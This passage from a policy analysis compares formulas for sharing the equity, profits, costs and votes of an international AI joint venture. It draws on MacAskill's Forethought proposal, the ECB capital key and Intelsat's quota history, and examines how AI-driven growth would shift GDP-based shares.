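The shares under each key add up to 100 percent, so the combined shares do too. Founders can average three or more keys in the same way if the weights add up to 1. The table compares an average with four other adjustments.

| Formula | Alta | Boria | Cassia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income key | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Population key | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Average, half income and half population | 27.5% | 30% | 42.5% |
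| Income key with a floor of 15% | 47.2% | 37.8% | 15% |
| Population key with a cap of 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Pools: 80% by income, 20% by population for renouncing states | 40% | 36.2% | 23.8% |
| Income key, compressed by taking square roots | 42.7% | 38.2% | 19.1% |

A floor guarantees each state a minimum share. Here it raises Cassia's share from 10 to 15 percent, and Alta and Boria divide the other 85 percent in the same ratio as before.

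Founders can also base a floor on the claims themselves. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) describes a rule by Giménez-Gómez and Peris that first pays every claimant an amount equal to the smallest claim, then divides the rest proportionally. Suppose Alta, Boria and Cassia claim $50 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion for closing their AI programmes, but the compensation fund holds only $60 billion. Each first receives $10 billion, which covers Cassia's whole claim. If Alta and Boria divide the remaining $30 billion in proportion to what they are still owed, they receive about $27 billion and $23 billion in total. A purely proportional rule would give Cassia $6 billion.

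A cap limits the largest share. Under the population key, it cuts Cassia's share by 25 percentage points, although Cassia is the poorest of the three. Caps usually exist to stop one member from dominating the others, which is a better reason to limit votes than to limit profit.

A venture can split its equity into separate pools and divide each pool by a different key. In the example, Alta hosts the venture and gives nothing up, so only Boria and Cassia receive shares from the pool for renouncing states. If every state could receive shares from every pool, the result would equal a weighted average of the keys. Pools are useful because each can have its own price, voting rights and conditions of entry.

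Compression raises every share to a power below 1 and then rescales the results to total 100 percent, which shrinks large shares relative to small ones. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) combines GDP with measures of economic openness, variability and reserves, then compresses the result using a power of 0.95, according to a paper on the G20's website. That power would barely change the income key, giving 49.4, 39.9 and 10.7 percent. One of the seabed formulas takes square roots, which is a power of 0.5. A power of 0 would make all shares equal.

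### MacAskill's pools of equity

MacAskill's proposal, published through Forethought in January 2026, divides the equity into pools. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Governments, companies and individuals outside the founding group could buy 23 percent in stages. The last 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, half of it split equally among them and half in proportion to population.

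| Part of the equity | MacAskill's reason | Fairness reason that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 52% | Feasibility, given American dominance in AI | Return on money invested |
| Other founders, 15% | Control of the chip supply chain, or existing intelligence ties | Return on money, and contribution of scarce equipment |
| For sale, 23% | Capital for successive training runs, and support from companies | Return on money invested |
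| Good standing, equal by country, 5% | Reward for complying | Sovereign equality |
| Good standing, by population, 5% | Reward for complying | Equal moral worth of people |

MacAskill doesn't explain why he splits the reserve in half. The American majority has the weakest basis in fairness. Investment can justify a 52 percent share for a country that pays for it, but not a rule that lets only one country buy that much. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to make AI safe.

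If all 193 UN members were in good standing, each would receive about 0.026 percent of the venture from the equal half of the reserve (5 percent divided by 193). India has 17.5 percent of the world's people, so it would also receive 17.5 percent of the other 5 percent, or 0.875 percent, for a total of about 0.9 percent. Tuvalu would get almost nothing from the population half, so its total would be about 0.026 percent. From an annual profit of $1 trillion, India would receive $9 billion, or $6.40 per person, and Tuvalu would receive $259 million, or $26,000 per person.

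The reserve therefore gives each Tuvaluan a large amount, but gives each Indian little compared with the $125 they would get if the whole venture used a population key. India could buy more from the 23 percent on sale. If investors paid for a $1 trillion training run and received 90 percent of the equity, each percentage point would cost $11.1 billion. India would have to spend about $27 billion to raise its holding from 0.9 percent to 3.3 percent, its share of world output.

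All investors would pay for the reserve in proportion to their holdings. Without it, a percentage point would cost $10 billion, and the United States would pay $520 billion for its 52 percent instead of about $578 billion.

When pools of shares carry different voting rights, a state's share of the votes can differ from its share of the equity. Together, the nine founders would hold 67 percent, just over the two-thirds that major decisions require. But if companies, which get no votes, bought the whole 23 percent and the venture counted only the other 77 percent, the United States' 52 percent would become 67.5 percent of the votes, enough to reach two-thirds alone. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a safeguard, which is that two-thirds of the founders must also agree, but the draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote share. A final treaty would need to include both conditions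 or fix the American vote at 52 percent regardless of who bought the rest.

### The European Central Bank's capital key

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, uses a much simpler hybrid formula. Under the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), each national central bank's share of the ECB's capital is the average of its country's share of the EU's population and its share of the EU's GDP at market prices. Bulgaria, for example, has about 1.5 percent of the EU's people but about half a percent of its output, and its central bank holds 0.98 percent of the capital. Germany's central bank holds 21.8 percent and Malta's holds 0.1 percent, according to the ECB's *Capital subscription* page.

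The ECB also uses the shares to divide its profit. It may put up to 20 percent of its net profit into a reserve, and distributes the rest to the 21 central banks in the euro area in proportion to their paid-up shares. The other six central banks pay in 3.75 percent of their subscriptions to help with running costs, but receive no profit and cover no losses. Germany's central bank therefore gets 26.3 percent of the distributed profit, while Poland's gets none, although it holds 6.1 percent of the capital.

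On most decisions, the six members of the ECB's executive board have one vote each, and the 21 national governors take turns using 15 votes. The governors from the five countries with the largest economies and financial sectors share four votes, so each can vote 80 percent of the time. The other 16 share 11 votes, so each can vote about 69 percent of the time. Malta's governor therefore votes almost as often as Germany's. But when the governors decide on capital, reserves or the distribution of profit, their votes are weighted by their national central banks' shares in the ECB's capital, and the executive board has no votes.

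The same half-and-half key would change ownership shares much more in a global venture, because incomes differ far more across the world than within the EU. The American share would be 15 percent instead of 25.6 percent under market-rate GDP, and India's would be 10.4 percent instead of 3.3 percent. The ECB's statute sets the two weights at 50 percent each without giving a reason, so it is a precedent for blending the keys but not an argument for any particular weight.

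### Who wants which weight

Let *w* now be the weight on population, and the rest of the weight fall on GDP. If country *i* has population *Pᵢ* and output *Yᵢ*, and the members together have *P* and *Y*, its share is

*sᵢ = Yᵢ/Y + w × (Pᵢ/P − Yᵢ/Y)*

The country gains from a higher *w* exactly when the expression in brackets is positive, that is, when its share of the population exceeds its share of output. Rearranging *Pᵢ/P > Yᵢ/Y* gives *Yᵢ/Pᵢ < Y/P*, so the country's GDP per head must be below the average for all members. This is also the test for choosing between the two keys outright. The table applies it to real countries, using market-rate GDP and assuming that all UN members take part.

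| Country | *w* = 0 (GDP) | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 (population) | Change for each extra 0.1 of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.6% | 15.0% | 4.3% | −2.1 points |
| Germany | 4.3% | 2.7% | 1.1% | −0.3 |
| China | 16.5% | 17.0% | 17.5% | +0.1 |
| India | 3.3% | 10.4% | 17.5% | +1.4 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% | +0.3 |

Each share changes at a constant rate as *w* rises, so a state that wants the largest possible share prefers a weight of either 0 or 1. With three or more keys, it prefers to put all the weight on the key that gives it the largest share, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. A state may still accept a compromise to keep others in the venture.

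A vote on the weight would therefore tend to produce an extreme. Alta and Boria both have above-average incomes, so if each state had one vote, they would choose the GDP key by two to one. If votes were allocated by population, Cassia would choose the population key alone.

*Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions* (Raupach, Davis and colleagues, 2014) also combines two keys, to divide the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit. Its formula gives population a weight of *w* and existing emissions a weight of 1 − *w*, so *w* = 0 divides the quota by existing emissions alone, which is called grandfathering. As *w* rises, countries with below-average emissions per person gain and those above the average lose.

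| Region | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 19% | 12% | 5% |
| India and its neighbours | 7% | 16% | 25% |

Raupach and colleagues favour a blend because sharing by population alone or by existing emissions alone would be nearly impossible for some countries. To have an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C, the world as a whole would have had to cut emissions by 5.5 percent a year. Sharing by population would require North America to cut by more than 15 percent a year, while sharing by existing emissions would leave developing countries little room to grow. Compared with sharing by existing emissions, an equal blend raises North America's required rate of cuts by about 30 percent and lowers Africa's by about 70 percent.

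Some of this reasoning also applies to AI. Moving from the income key to the half-and-half blend cuts Alta's share by 45 percent and more than quadruples Cassia's. But a smaller dividend does not force a state to dismantle power stations. Alta could manage on 5 percent of the profit, though it might not sign a treaty that offered so little. The case for blending ownership keys therefore depends more on which treaties states will accept than on what they can physically do.

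Raupach and colleagues also found that replacing emissions with GDP made only a moderate difference, because both are higher in richer countries. Founders should watch for this overlap when they choose weights. In a blend of equal parts income, AI chips and population, two of the three parts favour rich countries. This blend would give Alta 48.3 percent and Cassia 28.7, compared with 27.5 and 42.5 under the half-and-half blend.

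### Which formulas reward splitting and merging

Some hybrids let states gain by redrawing borders. Under the income key with a floor of 15 percent, Cassia could split into two countries and collect 30 percent. Under the population key with a cap of 50 percent, it could split into two equal countries, each with 37.5 percent, and recover its full 75 percent. Compression has the same problem, though at the IMF's power of 0.95 a country that split in half would gain only about 3.5 percent.

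*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) identifies the formulas that never reward members for merging or splitting. Among rules that divide the whole amount and give nobody a negative share, only weighted averages of proportional keys qualify, provided there are at least three potential claimants. The weights may depend on the amount to be divided and on the members' totals, such as their combined GDP, but not on how those totals are spread among the members.

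The ECB's key gives regions no financial incentive to become independent. MacAskill's reserve does, because half of it is divided equally among countries, though the incentive is weaker than if the whole venture were divided that way. If the venture made a profit of $1 trillion a year, a region of 100,000 people could gain about $2,600 per person a year by becoming independent under MacAskill's reserve, compared with more than $50,000 under fully equal shares.

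The weights may depend on the amount to be divided, so founders can also pay claims in order. In an earlier example, the members divided the first $400 billion of earnings by income, to repay investors, and the rest by population. Population then has a weight of one-third if the venture earns $600 billion, and nine-tenths if it earns $4,000 billion. Members still gain nothing by splitting or merging, and the investors' claim stays at $400 billion as earnings grow.

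### What could justify a particular weight

If two keys are both reasonable, the founders must still decide how much each should count. Users of one online climate calculator face the same choice. According to EcoEquity's *A New Idea as COP30 Approaches* (2025), they must choose how to weight a country's responsibility for emissions and its capability to act before they can find out its fair share. Founders of an AI venture could defend their choice of weights in at least three ways.

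**Moral uncertainty.** The weight could represent how likely each principle is to be correct. Suppose the founders think there is a 60 percent chance that profit should follow population and a 40 percent chance that it should follow income. A 60/40 blend gives Alta 23 percent, Boria 28 and Cassia 49. Forecasters also often combine conflicting predictions by averaging their probabilities.

Averaging two keys is not always the best response to uncertainty about which is right. If the founders adopt the population key alone, there is a 40 percent chance that Alta's share is wrong by 45 percentage points, so the average error is 18 points. With the blend, Alta's share is certain to be wrong, by 18 points if population is the right basis and by 27 if income is, so the average error is 21.6 points. The blend is better only if one large error is much worse than several small ones. That is plausible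 for a poor country, which could suffer badly if it wrongly received almost nothing.

It is also unclear whose probabilities should count. Alta's government would have a reason to report great confidence in the income key, and no one could show that it was lying.

**Several valid claims.** The founders might instead be confident that investors, poor people and renouncing states all have valid claims. They would then have to decide how large each claim is. If a claim is for a limited sum, such as compensation for investors' risk or money for basic needs, separate pools or payments in a set order suit it better than a fixed percentage.

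This justification only works if each key represents a valid claim. The equal-weight climate blend gives half its weight to existing emissions, a practice known as grandfathering. According to E-International Relations, Caney objects that grandfathering conflicts with the principle that whoever causes an environmental wrong should bear a proportionate cost. *Fair international protocols for the abatement of GHG emissions* starts from principles about population, past emissions and expected emissions. Combining those principles leads to equal allocations per person, with or without an adjustment for past emissions, rather than a blend with grandfathering. Similarly, a key that gives half its weight to GDP when dividing AI profits needs an argument that GDP gives a state some claim to profit, and the arguments for that are weak once investors have received their return.

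The founders could also choose a weight simply because everyone will sign. Suppose Alta will not join for less than 30 percent and Cassia will not join for less than 20. Under a blend of income and population, Alta accepts any *w* up to about 0.44 and Cassia accepts any *w* above about 0.15. If Boria accepts any of the results, all the weights in between are feasible. The founders would need another reason to choose among them, although a bargaining theory such as Nash's could predict where they would settle.

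Negotiators often split the difference between two keys, but the midpoint depends on which keys they propose. If Alta proposes the income key and Cassia the population key, Alta gets 27.5 percent at the midpoint. If Alta proposes the chip key instead, it gets 47.5 percent. Splitting the difference rewards whoever proposes the more extreme key, so the founders should judge the keys on their merits before averaging them.

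A settlement can still be worthwhile, because a venture that nobody joins pays nobody. But the IMF's experience suggests that agreeing on a formula does not end the argument. One principle behind its 2008 quota formula was that the results should be "broadly acceptable to the membership". A policy paper from the IMF (2026) reports that members now disagree about whether the formula still meets its principles, and have agreed to work on a new one. The paper on the G20's website adds that the formula is only a guide and has had limited influence on actual quotas.

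Of the three justifications, valid claims help the founders most in choosing weights, because the founders can argue about the size of an investment or the cost of meeting basic needs. Uncertainty and settlement are better reasons for accepting a compromise than for choosing its exact weight.

### Separate keys for costs, profits and votes

The IMF's difficulties arise partly because it uses one number for several purposes. A member's quota sets its mandatory contribution and most of its votes, and guides how much it can borrow. A poor country would like to contribute little but borrow a lot, and no single quota allows both. The Fund partly separates votes from quotas through its basic votes. A Boston University report by Maia Colodenco and colleagues examines restoring these to their original levels.

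A blend can create the same conflict in an AI venture. It may seem like a fair compromise for dividing profit, but divide costs poorly and give one state an unintended veto. If Alta, Boria and Cassia used the half-and-half key to divide a cost of $100 billion, Cassia would owe $42.5 billion, or 14 percent of its national income, while Alta would owe less than 2 percent of its own. If they used the key for votes and required a two-thirds majority, Cassia would be the only state able to block a decision by itself.

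The founders could use a separate key for each purpose. They could charge states for costs according to income, divide the profit left after repaying investors in proportion to population, and give each state one vote on safety rules. Each key would then apply where the argument for it is strongest, and nobody would have to find one weight that suited costs, profit and votes.

Separate keys for profit and votes also let states trade one for the other. Suppose Alta values 10 percentage points of the votes as much as 5 points of the profit, while Cassia would give up that many votes for 1 point of profit. If Cassia sells Alta the votes for 3 points of profit, both are better off. A single key for both would rule out this trade.

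But Cassia would be taking a risk, because the states with more votes might later change the profit key. The ECB's profit rule is written into a treaty, which reduces a similar risk, and some of the bank's financial decisions need the support of at least half of the shareholders, together holding at least two-thirds of the capital. An AI venture could go further and require a state's consent to any change that would reduce that state's share of the profit.

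## Recalculating shares when AI changes national economies

A state's share can shrink even if every state can veto changes to the profit key, because the figures used to calculate the key keep changing. Under a fixed key, the founders calculate each state's percentage once and write it into the treaty. Under an updated key, the treaty contains only the formula, and officials apply it to new figures every year or every few years. Shares of world GDP usually change slowly, so the two methods give similar results for a while, but they would soon diverge if AI made one economy grow much faster than the rest.

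### A leader that grows 20 percent a year

Suppose one country produces 26 percent of world output, about as much as the United States does now. Its economy grows by 20 percent a year for ten years, while all the others grow by 3 percent. The leader's output multiplies by 6.19 and everyone else's by 1.34, so its share becomes

*(26 × 6.19) / (26 × 6.19 + 74 × 1.34) = 62%*

The other countries are a third richer than at the start, but their combined share has fallen from 74 to 38 percent. If the venture made an annual profit of $1,000 billion, they would receive $360 billion less each year under an updated GDP key than under a fixed one.

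The next table shows what would happen to the leader under other keys if it started with the American shares of PPP GDP and population.

| Updated key | Leader's share at the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Market-rate GDP | 26% | 62% |
| PPP GDP | 14.5% | 44% |
| Half market-rate GDP, half population | 15% | 33% |
| Population | 4.3% | about 4.3% |
| Equal shares for states | 0.52% | 0.52% |

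Shares based on population would rarely change much in ten years, because they depend on births, deaths and migration. Equal shares change only when states join, leave or split. A formula weighted by need would reduce the leading country's share, because its people would be getting richer relative to everyone else. Shares based on money paid in would stay the same until the venture sold new ones, and then the leading country could afford to buy more of them than before.

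Computing power can change fastest. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American AI computing capacity more than tripled in 2024 and again in 2025.

### Whether AI will widen the gaps between countries

Growth of 20 percent a year is far above most economists' forecasts, but some people in the AI industry expect more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two forecasts from 2023 that have AI adding 1.5 or 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent a year and Leopold Aschenbrenner's of 30 percent or more. The table applies these rates to the leader and keeps everyone else at 3 percent.

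| Leader's annual growth | Leader's share of world GDP after ten years |
|---|---|
| 4.5% (1.5 points extra) | 29% |
| 5.8% (2.8 points extra) | 31% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 51% |
| 30% | 78% |

These numbers exaggerate the change if AI also speeds up growth elsewhere, so the important question is how quickly the benefits spread.

Some evidence suggests that the United States leads in using AI as well as in building it. Conversable Economist's blog post *AI and Future Growth* (2026) describes a survey in which American workers were more likely than workers elsewhere to use generative AI, and those who used it spent more of their working time on it. Companies and countries with better personnel management also tended to use it more. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares the current moment to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries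 pulled away from the others, and describes the administration's plans for American dominance in AI. A government that expects its economy to pull away from others has a clear interest in updating the GDP key.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme possibility, in which the United States gains share of world output as Britain did during the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share rose eightfold, and the post estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The American share is already a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's, from one-third to eight-thirds, would bring the share to 73 percent.

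The post, which is labeled speculative, also argues that growth could keep accelerating once AI and robots can do all work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster. But countries that trade extensively grow together as a bloc. A country could outgrow the others by refusing to trade with them only if it produced more than half of world output.

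The most serious objection is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, it might instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots. The post tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

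In the German example, competition between several American AI companies could leave most of the gains with the German manufacturers, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains itself. A joint venture with a monopoly could do the same, so more of Germany's benefit would have to come from its share of the venture's profit. The allocation key could therefore matter more under a joint venture, even if production spread widely.

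### Intelsat's first shares

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill based his plan, started with nearly fixed shares for its members and later switched to updated ones. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), which governments signed from August 1964, gave each member a quota that set its percentage of the costs, the ownership of the satellites and the votes. The United States had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

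Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat's quotas followed estimates of how much each member would use the system, based on its international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. If, for example, Americans made 50 of every 100 international calls, adding 20 long domestic calls would give them 70 out of 120, or 58 percent.

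There was a reasonable case for counting these calls, since a call from California to Hawaii could use a satellite just as a call to Japan could. But domestic use would be much larger in an AI venture that based shares on use. Americans would probably buy a great deal of AI from data centres in their own country, and the founders would have to decide whether those purchases should increase the United States' share.

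Intelsat's first quotas did not change with telephone traffic. The quotas fell only to make room for new members, whose original quotas could total no more than 17 percent. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 83 percent of its starting level of 61.0 percent, or 50.6 percent. (Forethought gives the starting quota as 60.1 percent and the minimum as 50.5, but 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9.) By the end of 1968 Intelsat had 63 members and the American quota was about 53 percent, according to COMSAT (1969), the American company that managed the system.

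The most important decisions needed the support of the United States and other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes, which gave the other founders some protection. But they accepted an American majority mainly because it was temporary. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. As Forethought explains, everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe would be in a better position to bargain later. The United States was willing to give up some later influence in return for a quick victory in the space race and control over early choices, such as the type of satellite.

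### The renegotiation of 1969 to 1973

The interim treaty required the members to consider new terms at a conference in 1969 and to aim for a replacement by January 1, 1970. The new terms had to protect existing investments and let every member help decide policy. The talks opened on time, but the replacement did not take effect until February 12, 1973. The old terms stayed in force until then, so the United States lost no votes because of the delay.

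The United States could also have blocked the new treaty. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the interim members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas. It still accepted terms that barred any board member from casting more than 40 percent of the votes.

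The other board members split any votes above that limit equally. If the American share was 50 percent and the board had 20 members, for example, each of the other 19 received about half a percentage point. The limit did not apply to ownership, so a country that used half of the system could still own half of it. Each country also had one vote in a separate assembly. A memo in the US National Archives had warned that such a body might make decisions at the expense of the largest users.

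Ownership now depended on actual use. The operating agreement, which the Macao government has published, required Intelsat to recalculate shares every March 1 based on what members had paid to use the satellites over the previous six months. Every member kept at least 0.05 percent. Members whose shares rose had to pay those whose shares fell.

Intelsat based the price of its shares on the original cost of its assets, minus depreciation and debts. This was reasonable for a satellite network whose charges were meant to cover its costs and a normal return on capital. The same method could be very unfair in an AI venture with large monopoly profits. Suppose the venture's data centres and other assets are worth $1,000 billion in its accounts, but investors would pay $5,000 billion for the whole business. If an updated key raises the leader's share from 26 to 62 percent, the leader would pay the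 other members $360 billion for equity worth $1,800 billion.

### What GDP would fail to measure

An updated GDP key depends on informative GDP figures, and AI may make them less so. Korinek and McKelvey estimated American AI production from the electricity that data centres use, which they converted into working hours for each type of chip and valued at rental prices. Spending rose about 2.4-fold, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. The price of AI output at a given level of performance was falling by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in what a dollar bought gives a 39-fold increase in the output that users received. Training grew more slowly, and the combined total grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

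GDP shares barely reflect growth in AI output because GDP is measured at current prices. If a country produces 16 times as much AI output and sells each unit for a sixteenth of the old price, its GDP stays the same. Businesses also buy much of this output to make other things, and national accounts subtract such purchases to avoid counting them twice. Free AI can even lower GDP. If patients in Cassia replace $2 billion of paid consultations with a free AI doctor, the country looks poorer in the GDP figures, although its people may be healthier.

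Correcting for quality would create a different problem. PIIE (2026), a summary of Korinek and McKelvey's work, puts the AI part of the American economy at about $250 billion in 2025, growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjustment for quality. Two more years at that rate would take it to $182 trillion at 2025 prices, more than the world now produces in a year. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) points out that such adjustments do not measure how much buyers value the improvement. For example, someone who already gets a good answer in two seconds may care little about getting it in one.

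Korinek and McKelvey also assumed that companies divide computing power about equally between training models and running them, because the true split is mostly unknown. Official statistics may not help much yet. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, write that little is known about the production of AI and its effect on the economy.

GDP includes the construction of data centres, so a key based on it would favour the venture's host. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, observes that AI-related investment accounts for a large share of recent American growth. If the venture added $5 trillion a year to output on American soil, the American share of world GDP would rise from 25.6 to 28.5 percent, and an updated key would give the United States more of the profit because it hosted the venture. The founders could avoid this by excluding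 the venture's output from the calculation.

A key based on surrendered capability has a worse problem, because nobody can observe what a state would have built if it had not stopped. Suppose Boria gives up a programme with 90,000 chips. Five years later it might have had 680,000 if its stock had grown by 50 percent a year, or 2.9 million if it had doubled every year. Counting the chips Boria has would be no better, since it may have stopped buying them because of the treaty. The founders would do better to fix this part of Boria's share when it stops, and then check only that it keeps its promise. In MacAskill's plan, inspectors would look for unauthorised training runs above 10²⁷ calculations, a threshold that members could change.

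### Which shares should change

Whether a share should change depends on why the state received it. If Boria bought 10 percent of the venture, growth in Alta does not change what Boria paid. In the earlier example, an updated GDP key would cut the share of every country except the leader by almost half in ten years. Investors who expected this would pay much less for their shares at the start, unless the treaty promised them the market value of any shares they lost.

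Claims based on population or need should change over time, because they concern people who are alive now. If the venture made an annual profit of $1 trillion and divided it by population, Nigeria's 240 million people would receive $125 each. If the founders fixed Nigeria's share at 3 percent and its population grew to 360 million, each person would receive only $83. A share weighted by need should likewise fall as a country becomes rich.

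The case for updating GDP-based shares is stronger for costs than for profit. If the leader comes to produce 62 percent of world output, it can afford to pay 62 percent of the venture's costs, so updating the cost key follows the ability-to-pay principle. Updating the profit key would give the most money to the country that had already gained most from AI. The leader could invest that money in further growth, which would raise its share again at the next calculation. Someone who believes that profit should follow each country's share of the world economy would have to accept this result, but it is a good reason to doubt that belief.

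Fixed shares can also work as insurance. Suppose Alta and Cassia do not know which of them will lead in AI, and each has an even chance. Under an updated key, the leader would receive $180 billion and the other $20 billion. If the value of money to each country rises with the square root of the amount, this gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed $80 billion. Both would therefore prefer a fixed $100 billion each.

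The insurance becomes less generous to the weaker country as the likely winner becomes clearer. If Alta has a 90 percent chance of leading, the gamble is worth $157 billion to Alta and $29 billion to Cassia. They can still agree on fixed payments, but Alta will insist on at least $157 billion of the $200 billion. Once Alta has won, it has no selfish reason to insure Cassia. The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power, so other countries can no longer expect it to bargain as if everyone had the same chance of leading. But it is still uncertain how much of the gain will spread abroad and whether China will catch up.

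Even likely winners might worry about being left behind later. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that stops anyone from leaving the rest behind. The argument could persuade smaller members of an American-led bloc, but it is less likely to persuade the United States, whose government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

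### Ways to limit the change

Several rules fall between fixed shares and full updating. The table applies them to the leader that starts with 26 percent of world GDP and grows by 20 percent a year.

| Rule for the GDP key | Leader's share after ten years |
|---|---|
| Recalculate every year | 62% |
| Use average GDP over the last five years | 55% |
| Recalculate, but never above 40% | 40% |
| Let the share rise by at most 1 percentage point a year | 36% |
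| Keep the original share | 26% |

Averaging helps with temporary shocks, such as a recession or a sudden fall in a currency, but it only delays the effect of steady growth, in this case by about two years. A limit on annual change is much more effective, but it would also slow changes that the founders want. For example, a country impoverished by war might wait years for the larger share that a need-weighted key should give it.

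The founders could also agree in advance on shares that depend on the outcome. They might recalculate shares by GDP until one country's share reached 40 percent, and then divide any excess over 40 percent by population. In the tenth year of the example, the excess would be 22 percent of the profit. If the profit were $1 trillion, that would be $27.50 for every person in the world. A state that is unsure whether it will lead might accept this rule now, but it would probably reject it after taking the lead.

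A set date for renegotiation lets members respond to events that no formula anticipated. The deadline in Forethought's draft treaty is five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. Shares of world output could change a lot in five years, though. If the leader's annual growth rose to 20 percent when AGI arrived, its share would go from 26 to 43 percent by the deadline. At 30 percent growth, it would reach 53 percent.

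Intelsat's members could postpone the hard questions because they expected the weaker side to gain strength. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to promise later concessions on AI if its dominance is growing. Other countries that expect to be weaker after AGI should try to settle now how profits will be divided, and postpone only the matters on which they could accept losing.

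They could also ask for an earlier conference, held whenever any country's share of world output has risen by 5 percentage points, which in the example would happen in the second year. The treaty should specify what happens if the conference fails. Under Intelsat's rule the old terms would continue, which would suit a leader that benefited from them. The treaty could instead cut the leader's votes to 40 percent and put part of its dividend into a trust until the members agreed on new terms.

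Such a penalty only works if the leader cannot take over the venture. MacAskill would place half of the computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. The switches would protect the founders' bargaining power in a later negotiation, but other countries would have to rely on the founders to use the switches for them.
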